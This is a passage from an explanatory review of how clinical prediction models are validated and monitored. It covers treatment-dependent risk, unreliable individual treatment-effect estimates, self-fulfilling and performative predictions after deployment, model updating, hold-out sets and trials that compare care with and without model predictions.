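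Keogh and van Geloven extended this idea to treatments that can start at any time. Their method has four steps.

1. Use the model to predict every patient's risk under one option, such as "no transplant".
2. Follow each patient only for as long as they keep to that option. A patient who gets a transplant leaves the comparison on that day.
3. Give more weight to similar patients who continue without one, using their changing test results.
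4. Compare the predictions with the weighted outcomes, using the usual measures of calibration and discrimination.

The check requires the date each treatment started and everything that influenced the decision to start it, even if the model uses none of this information.

In simulations where the researchers knew the right answer, the method correctly distinguished good models from bad ones. The shortcut made a well-calibrated model of untreated risk look badly calibrated and exaggerated how well the model ranked patients. When the researchers deliberately broke the method's assumptions, it made errors, especially in calibration, but these were smaller than the shortcut's in 58 of 64 comparisons.

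They also applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019, using 70% of the data to build models and 30% to test them. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years.

| | No transplant | Transplant now |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed risk divided by predicted risk | 0.98 | 1.06 |
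| Ranking of patients (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.749 | 0.561 |

Both models predict the average risk about right. The model of survival without a transplant also ranks patients fairly well, but the model of survival after a transplant ranks them little better than chance, as in Goudsmit and colleagues' American results. A ranking by benefit built from these two models would therefore be close to a ranking by urgency.

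This kind of validation can't detect a hidden confounder, because it relies on the same conditions as the model. In the example with unrecorded frailty, a model that predicts a 60% risk for severe patients without treatment would pass, because the weighted records also give 60%, even though the true risk is 44%. The check is still useful, because a model that fails it is probably wrong.

### Treating the people who should benefit most

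Confounding is much less of a problem in a randomised trial, so researchers can look for the patients who benefit most without guessing why doctors treated them. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) analysed 10,672 participants from two trials that randomly assigned people to a systolic blood pressure target of either 120 or 140 mmHg. Over three years, 7.7% of those with the lower target and 9.3% of those with the higher one had a major cardiovascular event, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

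To find out who gained the most, the researchers used a causal forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree divides people into groups by characteristics such as age and cholesterol, using splits that make the effect of treatment differ as much as possible between groups. It then compares the event rates of the two trial arms within each group. The method uses one half of the data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects, so that a chance difference that influences a split doesn't also distort the estimate. The researchers averaged 2,000 trees to predict each person's benefit.

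They then compared two rules for choosing who gets intensive treatment: a blood pressure of at least 130, which selected 7,943 people, and a predicted benefit above zero, which selected 8,563. By their estimate, intensive treatment prevented events in 1.65% of the first group and 9.36% of the second. Doctors would have to treat 61 people to prevent one event under the first rule, but only 11 under the second. Selecting people by a cardiovascular risk score did little better than the blood pressure rule, preventing events in about 2% of those selected.

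These results are hard to believe. The average reduction across everyone was 1.6 points, so if 8,563 people had a reduction of 9.36 points, the other 2,109 must have had an *increase* of about 30 points. Doctors would have no reason to expect lowering blood pressure to harm a fifth of these people so badly. The forest probably learned chance patterns in the trial data, and the researchers measured the benefit in the same trials.

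One of the paper's checks supports this reading. It would have given a value of 1 if benefit had varied between people as much as the forest predicted. It gave 0.54, so the real differences may have been only about half as large. Benefit could well vary somewhat, and Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa ask for validation in future research, but their figures do not show that doctors could prevent five times as many events per person treated.

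Inoue has since described other uses of the approach, including a reanalysis of an Oregon experiment with Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The original study found no significant effect of the insurance on blood pressure. The reanalysis found that blood pressure improved in one group, mainly people who had spent little or nothing on healthcare before. It is plausible that they benefited because they had the most to gain from being able to see a doctor, but plausible explanations are easier to find after seeing the results, so this one doesn't replace a second experiment.

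Researchers also look for patients who benefited from treatment in trials that found no overall effect. *Identifying treatment-responsive patient subgroups in a neutral clinical trial* re-examines a trial of intensive blood pressure reduction after bleeding in the brain. The researchers tried many ways of selecting patients and looked for the group with the lowest odds of a poor outcome compared with controls. They found 56 patients whose odds were about a fifth of the controls'. A search of this kind will find a group with low odds even if the treatment does nothing, and the researchers describe theirs as a way to generate hypotheses.

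### Why individual effects are unstable

A trial large enough to measure an average effect can be far too small to show how the effect varies. In a group of 500 people within a trial like those on blood pressure, with 250 in each arm and a risk of about 9%, chance alone could easily shift the measured difference between the arms by 5 percentage points in either direction. The average effect is only 1.6 points, so in many such groups the treatment will appear harmful or far more effective than it is.

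Chen and colleagues tested how serious this is in practice. They applied 17 methods, including causal forests and neural networks, to two large trials of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They fitted each method to two-thirds of a trial's patients, used it to predict who would benefit and who would be harmed, and checked the predictions in the remaining third.

In the data used for fitting, people predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse with it, and people predicted to benefit did better. This pattern disappeared in the remaining third of the data. The researchers repeated the test with many random splits, and also fitted the methods to one trial and checked them on the other. None of the 17 methods gave reliable predictions.

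These methods predicted that aspirin would harm some stroke patients, though it may help nearly all of them to a similar degree. A doctor who followed the predictions would have withheld aspirin from people it might have helped. The methods might do better with a drug whose effect varies more between patients, since with aspirin there may have been little variation to find.

The problem also affects researchers who are careful to split their data. *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized experiments"* (2025) points out that estimates can change substantially from one random split to another. Newer methods include this variation in the margin of error, so they report the uncertainty more accurately but do not reduce it.

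Even a perfect model of this kind would give only the average effect of treatment among similar patients, not the effect on each one. A letter in *JAMA*, *Prediction of Platelet Transfusion Outcomes in Preterm Newborns With Severe Thrombocytopenia*, discusses a model that predicts preterm babies' risk of bleeding or death under two transfusion strategies. The difference between the two risks is an average for babies with the same recorded characteristics, although the model's developers interpret it as an individualised treatment effect. If treatment lowers the risk of death from 40% to 25% in 100 similar patients, it may have saved 15 and harmed nobody, or saved 25 and killed 10. Nobody can tell which from the death rates, even in a trial. The average is still the best guide for choosing a treatment, provided that doctors don't mistake it for the effect on a particular patient.

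### Where the evidence is good enough, and what would improve it

How much these doubts matter depends on the size of the effect and on the decision. Keogh and van Geloven's models put the three-year risk of death at 54% without a liver transplant and 12% with one. An unrecorded factor would have to be extremely strong to account for all of that 42-point difference, so there is little doubt that transplants save lives. But the ranking of two patients on the same waiting list may depend on a difference of a few weeks of expected life, which unrecorded frailty could easily reverse.

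For preventive drugs, the safer approach is usually to apply the relative effect from trials to a good estimate of each person's untreated risk. This requires one well-measured number from the trials instead of a separate, uncertain estimate of the relative effect for each person. It misses any real variation in the relative effect, but so far it has held up better than attempts to predict that variation person by person. Researchers who believe they can do better should publish their predictions before the next large trial reports. If the people with the highest predicted benefit then gain more than the rest, and by roughly the predicted amount, that would answer many of the sceptics' objections.

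For donated organs, the obvious first step is to keep better records. Doctors can measure frailty with simple tests of grip, balance and getting up from a chair. If transplant services recorded the results for everyone on the waiting list, researchers could see how much the estimated benefit of a transplant changes when they account for frailty. A large change would mean that the old estimates were unreliable, and a small one would be reassuring, though other unrecorded factors might still distort the estimates.

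The UK liver scheme already involves some randomisation. Its computer chooses at random between two lists, so about one time in ten the patient at the top of the main list misses a liver by chance. Comparing these patients with those who were at the top when the main list was chosen would show how missing an offer affects patients, without bias from surgeons' reasons for choosing one patient over another. The result would be imprecise, because there may have been only a few hundred such cases so far and most of these patients probably got another offer soon. Drawing lots between patients with nearly equal scores would add many more cases with little loss of expected survival.

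## Whether good accuracy after deployment shows that a model is safe

Once a hospital starts using a model, doctors act on its predictions, and their actions change the outcomes used to check those predictions. Close agreement between predictions and outcomes therefore doesn't prove that the model works, and a drop in accuracy isn't necessarily a reason to update it or switch it off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

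### How a harmful model can look more accurate

Their example is the cancer centre described earlier, which reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients most likely to survive six months. They assume that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but works against fast-growing ones. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive that long with treatment and 30% without it.

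The centre used to treat everyone, so a model built on its records predicts 70% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% for patients with fast-growing ones. The centre then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
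| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the AUC rises by 0.10. When a model sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were given the better outlook and the share of people who died who were given the worse one. Before the change, these shares are 70 of 120 (58%) and 50 of 80 (63%), so the AUC is about 0.60. After the change, both are 70 of 100, so the AUC is 0.70. The model ranks patients better because the centre has made outcomes even worse for patients with a poor outlook.

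The result doesn't depend on these figures. If a treatment helps every group at least a little, and a hospital reserves it for patients with a good outlook, the AUC cannot fall. If the hospital used to treat everyone, patients with a poor outlook lose the treatment and do worse. If it used to treat nobody, patients with a good outlook gain the treatment and do better. Both changes widen the gap in outcomes between the groups, but only the second helps patients. This is true however accurate the model was on past records, so external validation doesn't protect against the harm.

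Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of baseline risk and treatment effect. They found harmful models whose AUC rose after deployment even when the treatment effects were ordinary in size, and some of the rises were larger than 0.1. Such models can therefore arise in ordinary circumstances, but the simulations don't measure how many hospitals use one.

### How a helpful model can look less accurate

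A model's accuracy can also fall because doctors used it to treat people at high risk. Suppose 100 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack, another 100 have a 10% risk, and nobody takes a preventive drug. Doctors start using a model and give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, but the AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A manager who looked only at the AUC might switch off a model whose use had prevented 20 heart attacks.

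So a change in AUC means little unless we also know whom doctors treated before the model was deployed and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
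| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre is in the first row of the table and the heart attack example is in the last. The table relies on only one group's treatment changing in each case. If the AUC rises, the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart, and if we know which group's treatment changed, we can work out whether that group got better or worse.

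The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no characteristic, that doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. Suppose instead that doctors used to treat half of each group, and that 30% of high-risk patients and 15% of low-risk patients had the outcome. Doctors now treat only the high-risk group. The next table shows two treatments that both fit those past records.

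| | Treatment that halves everyone's risk | Treatment that mainly helps low-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients: risk untreated, treated | 40%, 20% | 32%, 28% |
| Low-risk patients: risk untreated, treated | 20%, 10% | 25%, 5% |
| Average risk before the model | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Average risk under the model | 20% | 26.5% |
| AUC before and after | 0.61, 0.50 | 0.61, 0.52 |

The AUC falls by about the same amount in both columns, but the model helps patients in one and harms them in the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer their table for working out whether a model did harm after a hospital deployed it without a proper test. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

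### What calibration can and cannot reveal

A calibration check would have revealed the cancer centre's mistake, because the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. In the heart attack example, the model predicted a 40% risk of heart attack for the high-risk group, but only 20% had one. Worse outcomes than predicted are a warning and better ones are encouraging, but either could have another cause, such as a change in how ill patients are when they arrive.

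Updating a model, the usual response to poor calibration, can hide the harm. If the cancer centre updates its model to predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, the model will be well calibrated again and will still have its higher AUC of 0.70. It will look at least as good on both standard measures as when it was introduced, even though 20 more patients in every 200 die within six months.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, without being updated, then deploying it has changed nothing that affects the predicted outcome. The model's predictions match each group's risk under past care. If the same predictions also match each group's risk under the new policy, no group's risk has changed. Either doctors are treating each group as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to that group's outcome.

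Van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, because a model predicts one outcome and patients care about several. When the aim is to stop an ineffective treatment, steady calibration is a good sign. Suppose the cancer centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

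Steady calibration doesn't rule out harm either. Suppose patients in a group have a 30% risk, and doctors start giving them all a drug that lowers the risk to 20% in robust patients and raises it to 40% in frail ones. If half the group is frail and frailty isn't one of the model's inputs, the average risk stays at 30% and the model stays calibrated. The theorem holds because the drug has no average effect in the group, but the frail patients are worse off.

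The theorem also applies only to models of risk under past care. A model that predicts risk without treatment should appear to overestimate risk once doctors start treating the people it flags. Researchers can use the weighting method from the previous section to check whether its predictions are still accurate.

### When a forecast ends treatment

Self-fulfilling predictions are especially hard to detect when acting on them leads to the patient's death. People whose hearts have been restarted after a cardiac arrest often remain in a coma. Doctors use physical examinations, brain recordings and scans to judge whether they are likely to wake up and recover reasonably well. If the outlook seems hopeless, the doctors and the family may decide to stop life support. The patient then dies, and the forecast appears to have been right even if the patient might have recovered with continued treatment.

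Suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients on life support, and 20 of them would recover if life support continued. Doctors stop it for 90 patients, including 18 of those 20. Of the ten who stay on life support, two recover. The records will show that 98 of the 100 had a poor outcome, so the test will seem wrong 2% of the time when it is actually wrong 20% of the time. If researchers publish the 2% figure, other hospitals may rely on the test even more. Adding thousands of patients whose doctors acted the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

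Doctors' forecasts after cardiac arrest may still be right in most cases, since many of these patients have severe brain damage, but it is hard to learn how often the forecasts are wrong. One remedy is to study a new test while hiding its results from the doctors who decide about life support. This helps less if the test tends to agree with signs the doctors can already see, because they will still withdraw support mostly from patients with bad results. Another remedy is to study hospitals that rarely withdraw support, although their patients and care may differ in other ways. Waiting longer before deciding gives more patients time to show signs of recovery, but it also prolongs intensive care for those who won't recover.

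Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a formal model could create the same trap. In their hypothetical case, a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO from such patients, and they die. When researchers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but nobody will find out whether it now works for these patients, because none of them receives it.

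### The disputed drop in the Epic sepsis model's accuracy

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which an alert prompts doctors to give fluids and drugs, the patient never goes into septic shock, and the successful alert counts as a false alarm. This could excuse any sepsis model that does badly after deployment, including Epic's. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool, but a 2021 outside study by Andrew Wong and colleagues found 0.63. Most people have read that result as evidence of a poor model, but van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest it could be interpreted differently, because an AUC can also fall when doctors act on the predictions and help patients.

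A rough calculation shows how many sepsis cases the alerts would have had to prevent. Suppose a tool flags 200 of 1,000 patients and, if nobody responded to the alerts, 48 of the flagged patients and 22 of the others would develop sepsis. The AUC would then be 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. For successful treatment alone to lower it to 0.63, the alerts would have to prevent 30 of the 48 cases, or more than 60%. Preventing 10 would still be a considerable achievement, but it would lower the AUC only to about 0.73.

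Success in preventing sepsis could therefore explain part of the drop in AUC, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the score as a yes or no. However, it starts from the lowest AUC that Epic claimed, and a higher one would require an even larger effect. The explanation also works only if doctors saw the alerts and acted on them while the researchers were collecting data. Anyone who defends the tool this way should be able to show that treatment changed and sepsis became less common after the alerts began. In the example, the rate would have fallen from 7% of all patients to 4%, which a large hospital should notice.

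### Updating a model on records it has changed

Most models eventually need updating because patients, treatments and tests change. The simplest way is to refit the model to the most recent records. In 2019 Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh warned that this can go wrong once doctors have successfully acted on the model's predictions. In a reply published the same year, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agreed and explained that the new version will classify high-risk people as low-risk, because it learns from similar people whom doctors treated. The pneumonia and asthma example had the same problem, but here the earlier version of the model helps to cause it by prompting the treatment.

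Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use flu vaccination to illustrate how acting on a predicted risk can make that risk look low. A high risk of flu persuades people to get vaccinated, so flu becomes rare, and someone who looks only at the new figures might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine. They then work out what happens if a hospital makes the same mistake each time it updates its model.

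Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of an emergency admission without extra care and a 10% risk with it. The hospital gives extra care to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and it refits the model every year to the previous year's records.

| Version | Predicted risk | Extra care? | Actual risk while this version is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40% |
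| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | No | 40% |

Each version is accurate for the records used to build it but inaccurate for the year in which doctors use it. The patients go without extra care every second year.

A more gradual response from doctors can stop the swings. Suppose doctors lower the actual risk by half a point for each percentage point of predicted risk. The predictions then go from 40% to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and settle at about 26.7%. Liley and colleagues prove that the predictions settle if the actual risk responds weakly enough to them. If a one-point rise in the prediction lowers the actual risk by a point or more near the point where the two are equal, the predictions usually end up alternating between two values.

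The settled prediction of 26.7% is accurate only for patients whose doctors have seen it. If those doctors did nothing, the risk would still be 40%, and they can't learn that from the prediction. The patients also do worse than they did under version 1, when doctors saw a prediction of 40% and brought the risk down to 20%, although version 1 required more care. Liley and colleagues show that the settled model is not, in general, the best use of limited resources.

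They also prove that a better method of fitting the model can worsen its measured performance, because each version is tested on outcomes that the previous version influenced. A hospital might then reject an improved model because the old one seems more accurate.

Alternatively, doctors could keep using version 1 to decide who gets extra care, then use version 2 to see who needs still more. Version 2's prediction of 10% in the table is correct if everyone understands it as the risk that remains after doctors have acted on version 1. Liley and colleagues found that this can gradually bring everyone to a similar level of risk, but it may cost a great deal, and under some conditions the predictions become chaotic.

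### The theory of predictions that change outcomes

The same problem arises outside medicine. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and develops a general theory of what happens when people keep retraining models that make such predictions.

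Their key idea is that every model produces its own data. If θ stands for a model, D(θ) is the set of patients and outcomes that results when doctors use it. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error of any model on the data that it produces itself. Retraining it on those data gives back the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on its own data is lower than any other model's error on the data that the other model produces.

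Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and their formulas apply equally well to patients. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have good signs and a 70% chance of survival, and the other half have bad signs and a 30% chance. Once doctors have a model, they put more effort into the patients with higher predicted chances of survival. Each percentage point that a prediction is above 50% raises the patient's actual chance by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

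| Model in use | Predicted survival, good and bad signs | Actual survival, good and bad signs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on records from before any model | 70%, 30% | 75%, 25% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7%, 23.3% | 76.7%, 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 0.170 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The "optimal" model exaggerates by ten points and still has the lowest error, because it pushes survival closer to 0% or 100%, where outcomes are easier to predict. Patients with bad signs do worse with each more accurate model, and their survival falls from 30% with no model to 20% with the optimal one.

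Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if small changes in the model cause only small changes in outcomes and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never produce a stable model. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee of stability to many more ways of updating a model.

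Stability is the wrong goal for a hospital that wants patients to do better, although it would make a model easier to trust. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however strongly they influence events, but that these predictions are often undesirable. A hospital can therefore always find a model that passes an accuracy check, but using that model may still harm patients.

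### How much accuracy a single update can cost

Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by simulating the use of models in intensive care. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, they used records of 130,000 admissions in New York and Boston. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients who would have the outcome, then measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it did not flag.

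HealthDay (2023) reported that a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Specificity also fell by 8% to 15% when researchers built the model after the hospital had started using another model to predict kidney injury. Doctors had prevented some kidney injuries and therefore some deaths, so the early signs looked less dangerous in the new records than they were. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

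These losses depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often doctors respond to a prediction and how well their treatment works. A model that doctors mostly ignore would do little damage to the records. But hospitals often use several models at once, and the simulation suggests that checking each model separately could miss how one affects another.

### Monitoring when treatment changes the outcome

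To monitor a model properly, a hospital needs to record each prediction, whether a doctor saw it, what the doctor did and what happened to the patient. Vaid recommends tracking everyone whose care a prediction has influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often doctors follow a model's recommendations, because a model that seems to be getting worse while doctors follow it closely may be succeeding. At the cancer centre, records like these would have shown that doctors had stopped treating fast-growing tumours and that survival had fallen from 50% to 30%. Other things can change at the same time, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to compare doctors randomly given the model with doctors who don't have it.

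The hospital also has to decide what monitoring should measure. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days to argue that monitoring needs a causal target. Checking whether the model still predicts the risk patients would face without extra support requires different data from checking whether fewer patients are readmitted because of the model.

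One way to answer the first question is to compare predictions with outcomes only among patients who have the same characteristics and received the same treatment. In the emergency admission example, the risk without extra care should stay at 40% whether doctors give extra care to a fifth of the group or to four-fifths. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) combines this idea with a CUSUM chart, which adds up small differences between predicted and observed outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The limit controls how often false alarms occur, even if the model or the way doctors use it changes over time.

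The comparison is valid if the records include every important reason for treatment, or if any bias from missing reasons stays constant. A new model can easily change that bias. If doctors used to give extra care almost at random and now give it to the frailest patients, the patients who don't get it will be healthier than before, and the model will seem to overestimate their risk. The method is also weak for the kinds of patients doctors nearly always treat, because few of them are left untreated to check, and mistakes about these patients are often the most dangerous.

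Newer methods aim to detect whether the model itself is changing the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes one called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which looks for changes in a stream of data and tries to separate those caused by the model from those with outside causes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes OP-AB, which tests a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer to whether predictions are affecting outcomes. A hospital could repeat the test regularly, since the answer may change. Either method would be useful before an update, because it could warn the hospital against retraining on the latest records without accounting for the model's effect on them. But the answer would be yes for both the cancer centre's harmful model and the one that prevented heart attacks, so a hospital would still have to find out whether patients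 were better off.

### Keeping a group without predictions

A more direct solution is a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody calculates a prediction. Their doctors treat them as they would without the model, so it doesn't influence their records. Researchers can use these records to update the model, and can compare these patients with everyone else to see what effect the model has had.

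People in the hold-out set lose whatever benefit the model brings. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a 40% risk of emergency admission without extra care and a 10% risk with it, and none would get that care without a prediction. Holding out 50 of them would lead to about 15 extra admissions and let the hospital estimate the 40% risk to within about 14 percentage points. Holding out 200 would lead to about 60 extra admissions and narrow the margin to about 7 points. The smaller group is probably enough if the hospital only needs to know that the risk is above its 20% threshold.

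*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) gives a method for choosing the size of a hold-out set, the group of patients treated without the model's predictions. It recommends choosing a set that is too large over one that is too small, because each extra person adds at most a fixed amount of harm, while too small a set can produce a bad model that affects everyone else. It also advises hospitals to plan how they will update a model before they start using it. That is sound advice, since nobody can add a hold-out set to past records. But for emergency treatments such as ECMO, few doctors would agree to ignore a prediction that could save a life, and a hold-out set would be hard to justify.

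*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) suggests a way to learn what would happen without the model while still letting every patient benefit from it. Doctors first record what they would do without the prediction, then see it and make the real decision. Suppose doctors plan to treat 30 of 100 similar patients, but treat 80 after seeing the predictions. Of the 80 treated patients, 10% die, and of the 20 untreated patients, 40% die, which makes 16 deaths. If the same death rates applied under the original plan, 3 of the 30 treated patients and 28 of the 70 untreated patients would have died, so the model would have prevented about 15 deaths.

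The same calculation can correct an update or test it before deployment. In a simulation by Boeken and colleagues, using a model reduced the rate of a bad outcome from about 50% to about 3%. They then retrained the model on the new records in the ordinary way. Before deploying the new version, they estimated that it would raise the rate by about 47 percentage points, eliminating the benefit. The formula printed in the paper implies a smaller first improvement, to about 22%, but the retrained model would still undo it. Using the doctors' intended treatments, they could instead recover the original risk and build an update that kept the benefit.

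This approach needs no hold-out set, but like the other estimates from patient records, it requires the records to include everything that affects both treatment and outcome. It also requires doctors to record honestly, before they see the prediction, how they would treat the patient without it. A busy doctor who knows that a prediction is about to appear may not think hard about this, and after years of using the model may no longer know. The recorded plans would then be a poor guide to what would happen without the model, and the estimated benefit could be too high.

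## Whether patients do better when clinicians act on predictions

An accurate model may not help patients, and its AUC can rise after deployment while more of them die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want a comparison between patients whose doctors have the model and similar patients whose doctors don't. Such comparisons are rare. In *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, Shroff (2026) counts 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had measured outcomes such as death or readmission for only three.

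Evidence from existing treatment trials can sometimes show that acting on predictions helps patients, without a direct comparison of care with and without the predictions. For example, trials have already measured what statins do, so a model that only estimates who is at risk needs less proof of its own. A direct comparison matters most when nobody has tested the treatment on the kind of patients the model selects, or when the benefit depends on how doctors respond to the predictions.

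### Ways to make the comparison

The simplest method is to compare outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model, but outcomes may already be changing for other reasons. If better nursing is reducing deaths on the wards from 10% to 9% to 8% over three years, a useless model introduced in the second year will appear to have saved lives. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that most studies of electronic warning scores had this weakness. It is still common. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* pooled 11 studies of NEWS, a score based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. The odds of death were 21% lower with the score, but eight of the studies were uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons and only one was a randomised trial.

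Comparing patients by whether staff responded to an alert can make responding look more effective than it is. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* studied 2,906 patients who triggered an alert. It compared the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But a patient whose heart stopped before staff could respond would have counted in the second group. Eight such patients who would otherwise have been reassessed or treated would account for the whole difference.

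In a staggered introduction, hospitals or wards start using the model on different dates, so researchers can account for changes over time by comparing those that have started with those that have not. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a model this way. Nurses received the model's alerts, reviewed the patients' records remotely and contacted the hospital's rapid-response team. After statistical adjustment, patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals with the system. Adjustment may not remove every difference between hospitals that start early and those that start late.

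A stepped-wedge trial reduces this problem by randomly choosing the order in which wards start using a tool. Critical Care Reviews describes such a trial in five Saudi hospitals, where wards switched on a sepsis alert in nine steps. Before each ward's turn, the computer calculated the alerts but hid them. The alerts reduced the risk of death in hospital within 90 days by about 15%. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the covid-19 pandemic began partway through. Comparing wards in the same month removes the effect of the pandemic shared by all wards, but not the effect of some wards being hit harder than others.

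Researchers can also randomise wards, doctors or individual patients at the start, so that both groups run at the same time throughout the study. Randomising patients balances the groups best, but a doctor who sees the score for some patients may start to treat the others differently. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem, but it leaves fewer units to compare, and patients move between them. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* describes a plan to randomise rooms on an 85-bed heart floor to show or hide a display of each patient's changing risk. In the trial, the display did not improve outcomes. Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the rooms with the display and tended to put sicker patients there, which partly undid the randomisation.

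Another design randomises the treatment instead of the use of the model, but only for patients whose risk score doesn't settle whether to treat them. It directly tests whether doctors can safely withhold the treatment at that level of risk. Cancer researchers have used this design on a large scale.

### Withholding chemotherapy on a gene score

After surgery for early breast cancer, chemotherapy can prevent a recurrence, but many women would have stayed well without it. Oncotype DX measures the activity of 21 genes in the tumour and gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100. In the TAILORx trial, which published its main results in 2018, women with scores up to 10 received hormone therapy alone, and those with scores of 26 or more also received chemotherapy, according to *The clinician's perspective on the 21-gene assay in early breast cancer*. The trial randomised the 6,711 women with scores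 in between.

MINDACT, first reported in 2016, randomised women when a 70-gene test disagreed with a forecast based on clinical features such as tumour size. Its main group was women at high risk according to the clinical forecast but low risk according to the gene test. RxPONDER, reported in 2021, tested Oncotype DX in women whose cancer had spread to one to three lymph nodes. It randomised 5,083 women with scores of 25 or below, of whom 5,018 took part.

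The newest trial, OPTIMA, reported in 2026, randomised 4,429 people to standard treatment with chemotherapy or to a strategy of using another gene test, Prosigna, to decide who received it. The University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy* gives the results for the 68% with low scores. The table shows the share of patients alive and free of recurrence, except for MINDACT, where it shows the share alive without distant spread.

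| Trial and follow-up | Patients compared | With chemotherapy | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAILORx, nine years | 6,711 with middling scores | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| MINDACT, five years | About 1,500 with high clinical and low genetic risk | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| RxPONDER, five years, after menopause | About 3,350 | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| RxPONDER, five years, before menopause | About 1,670 | 93.9% | 89.0% |
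| OPTIMA, five years | About 3,000 with low scores | 94.8% | 93.6% |

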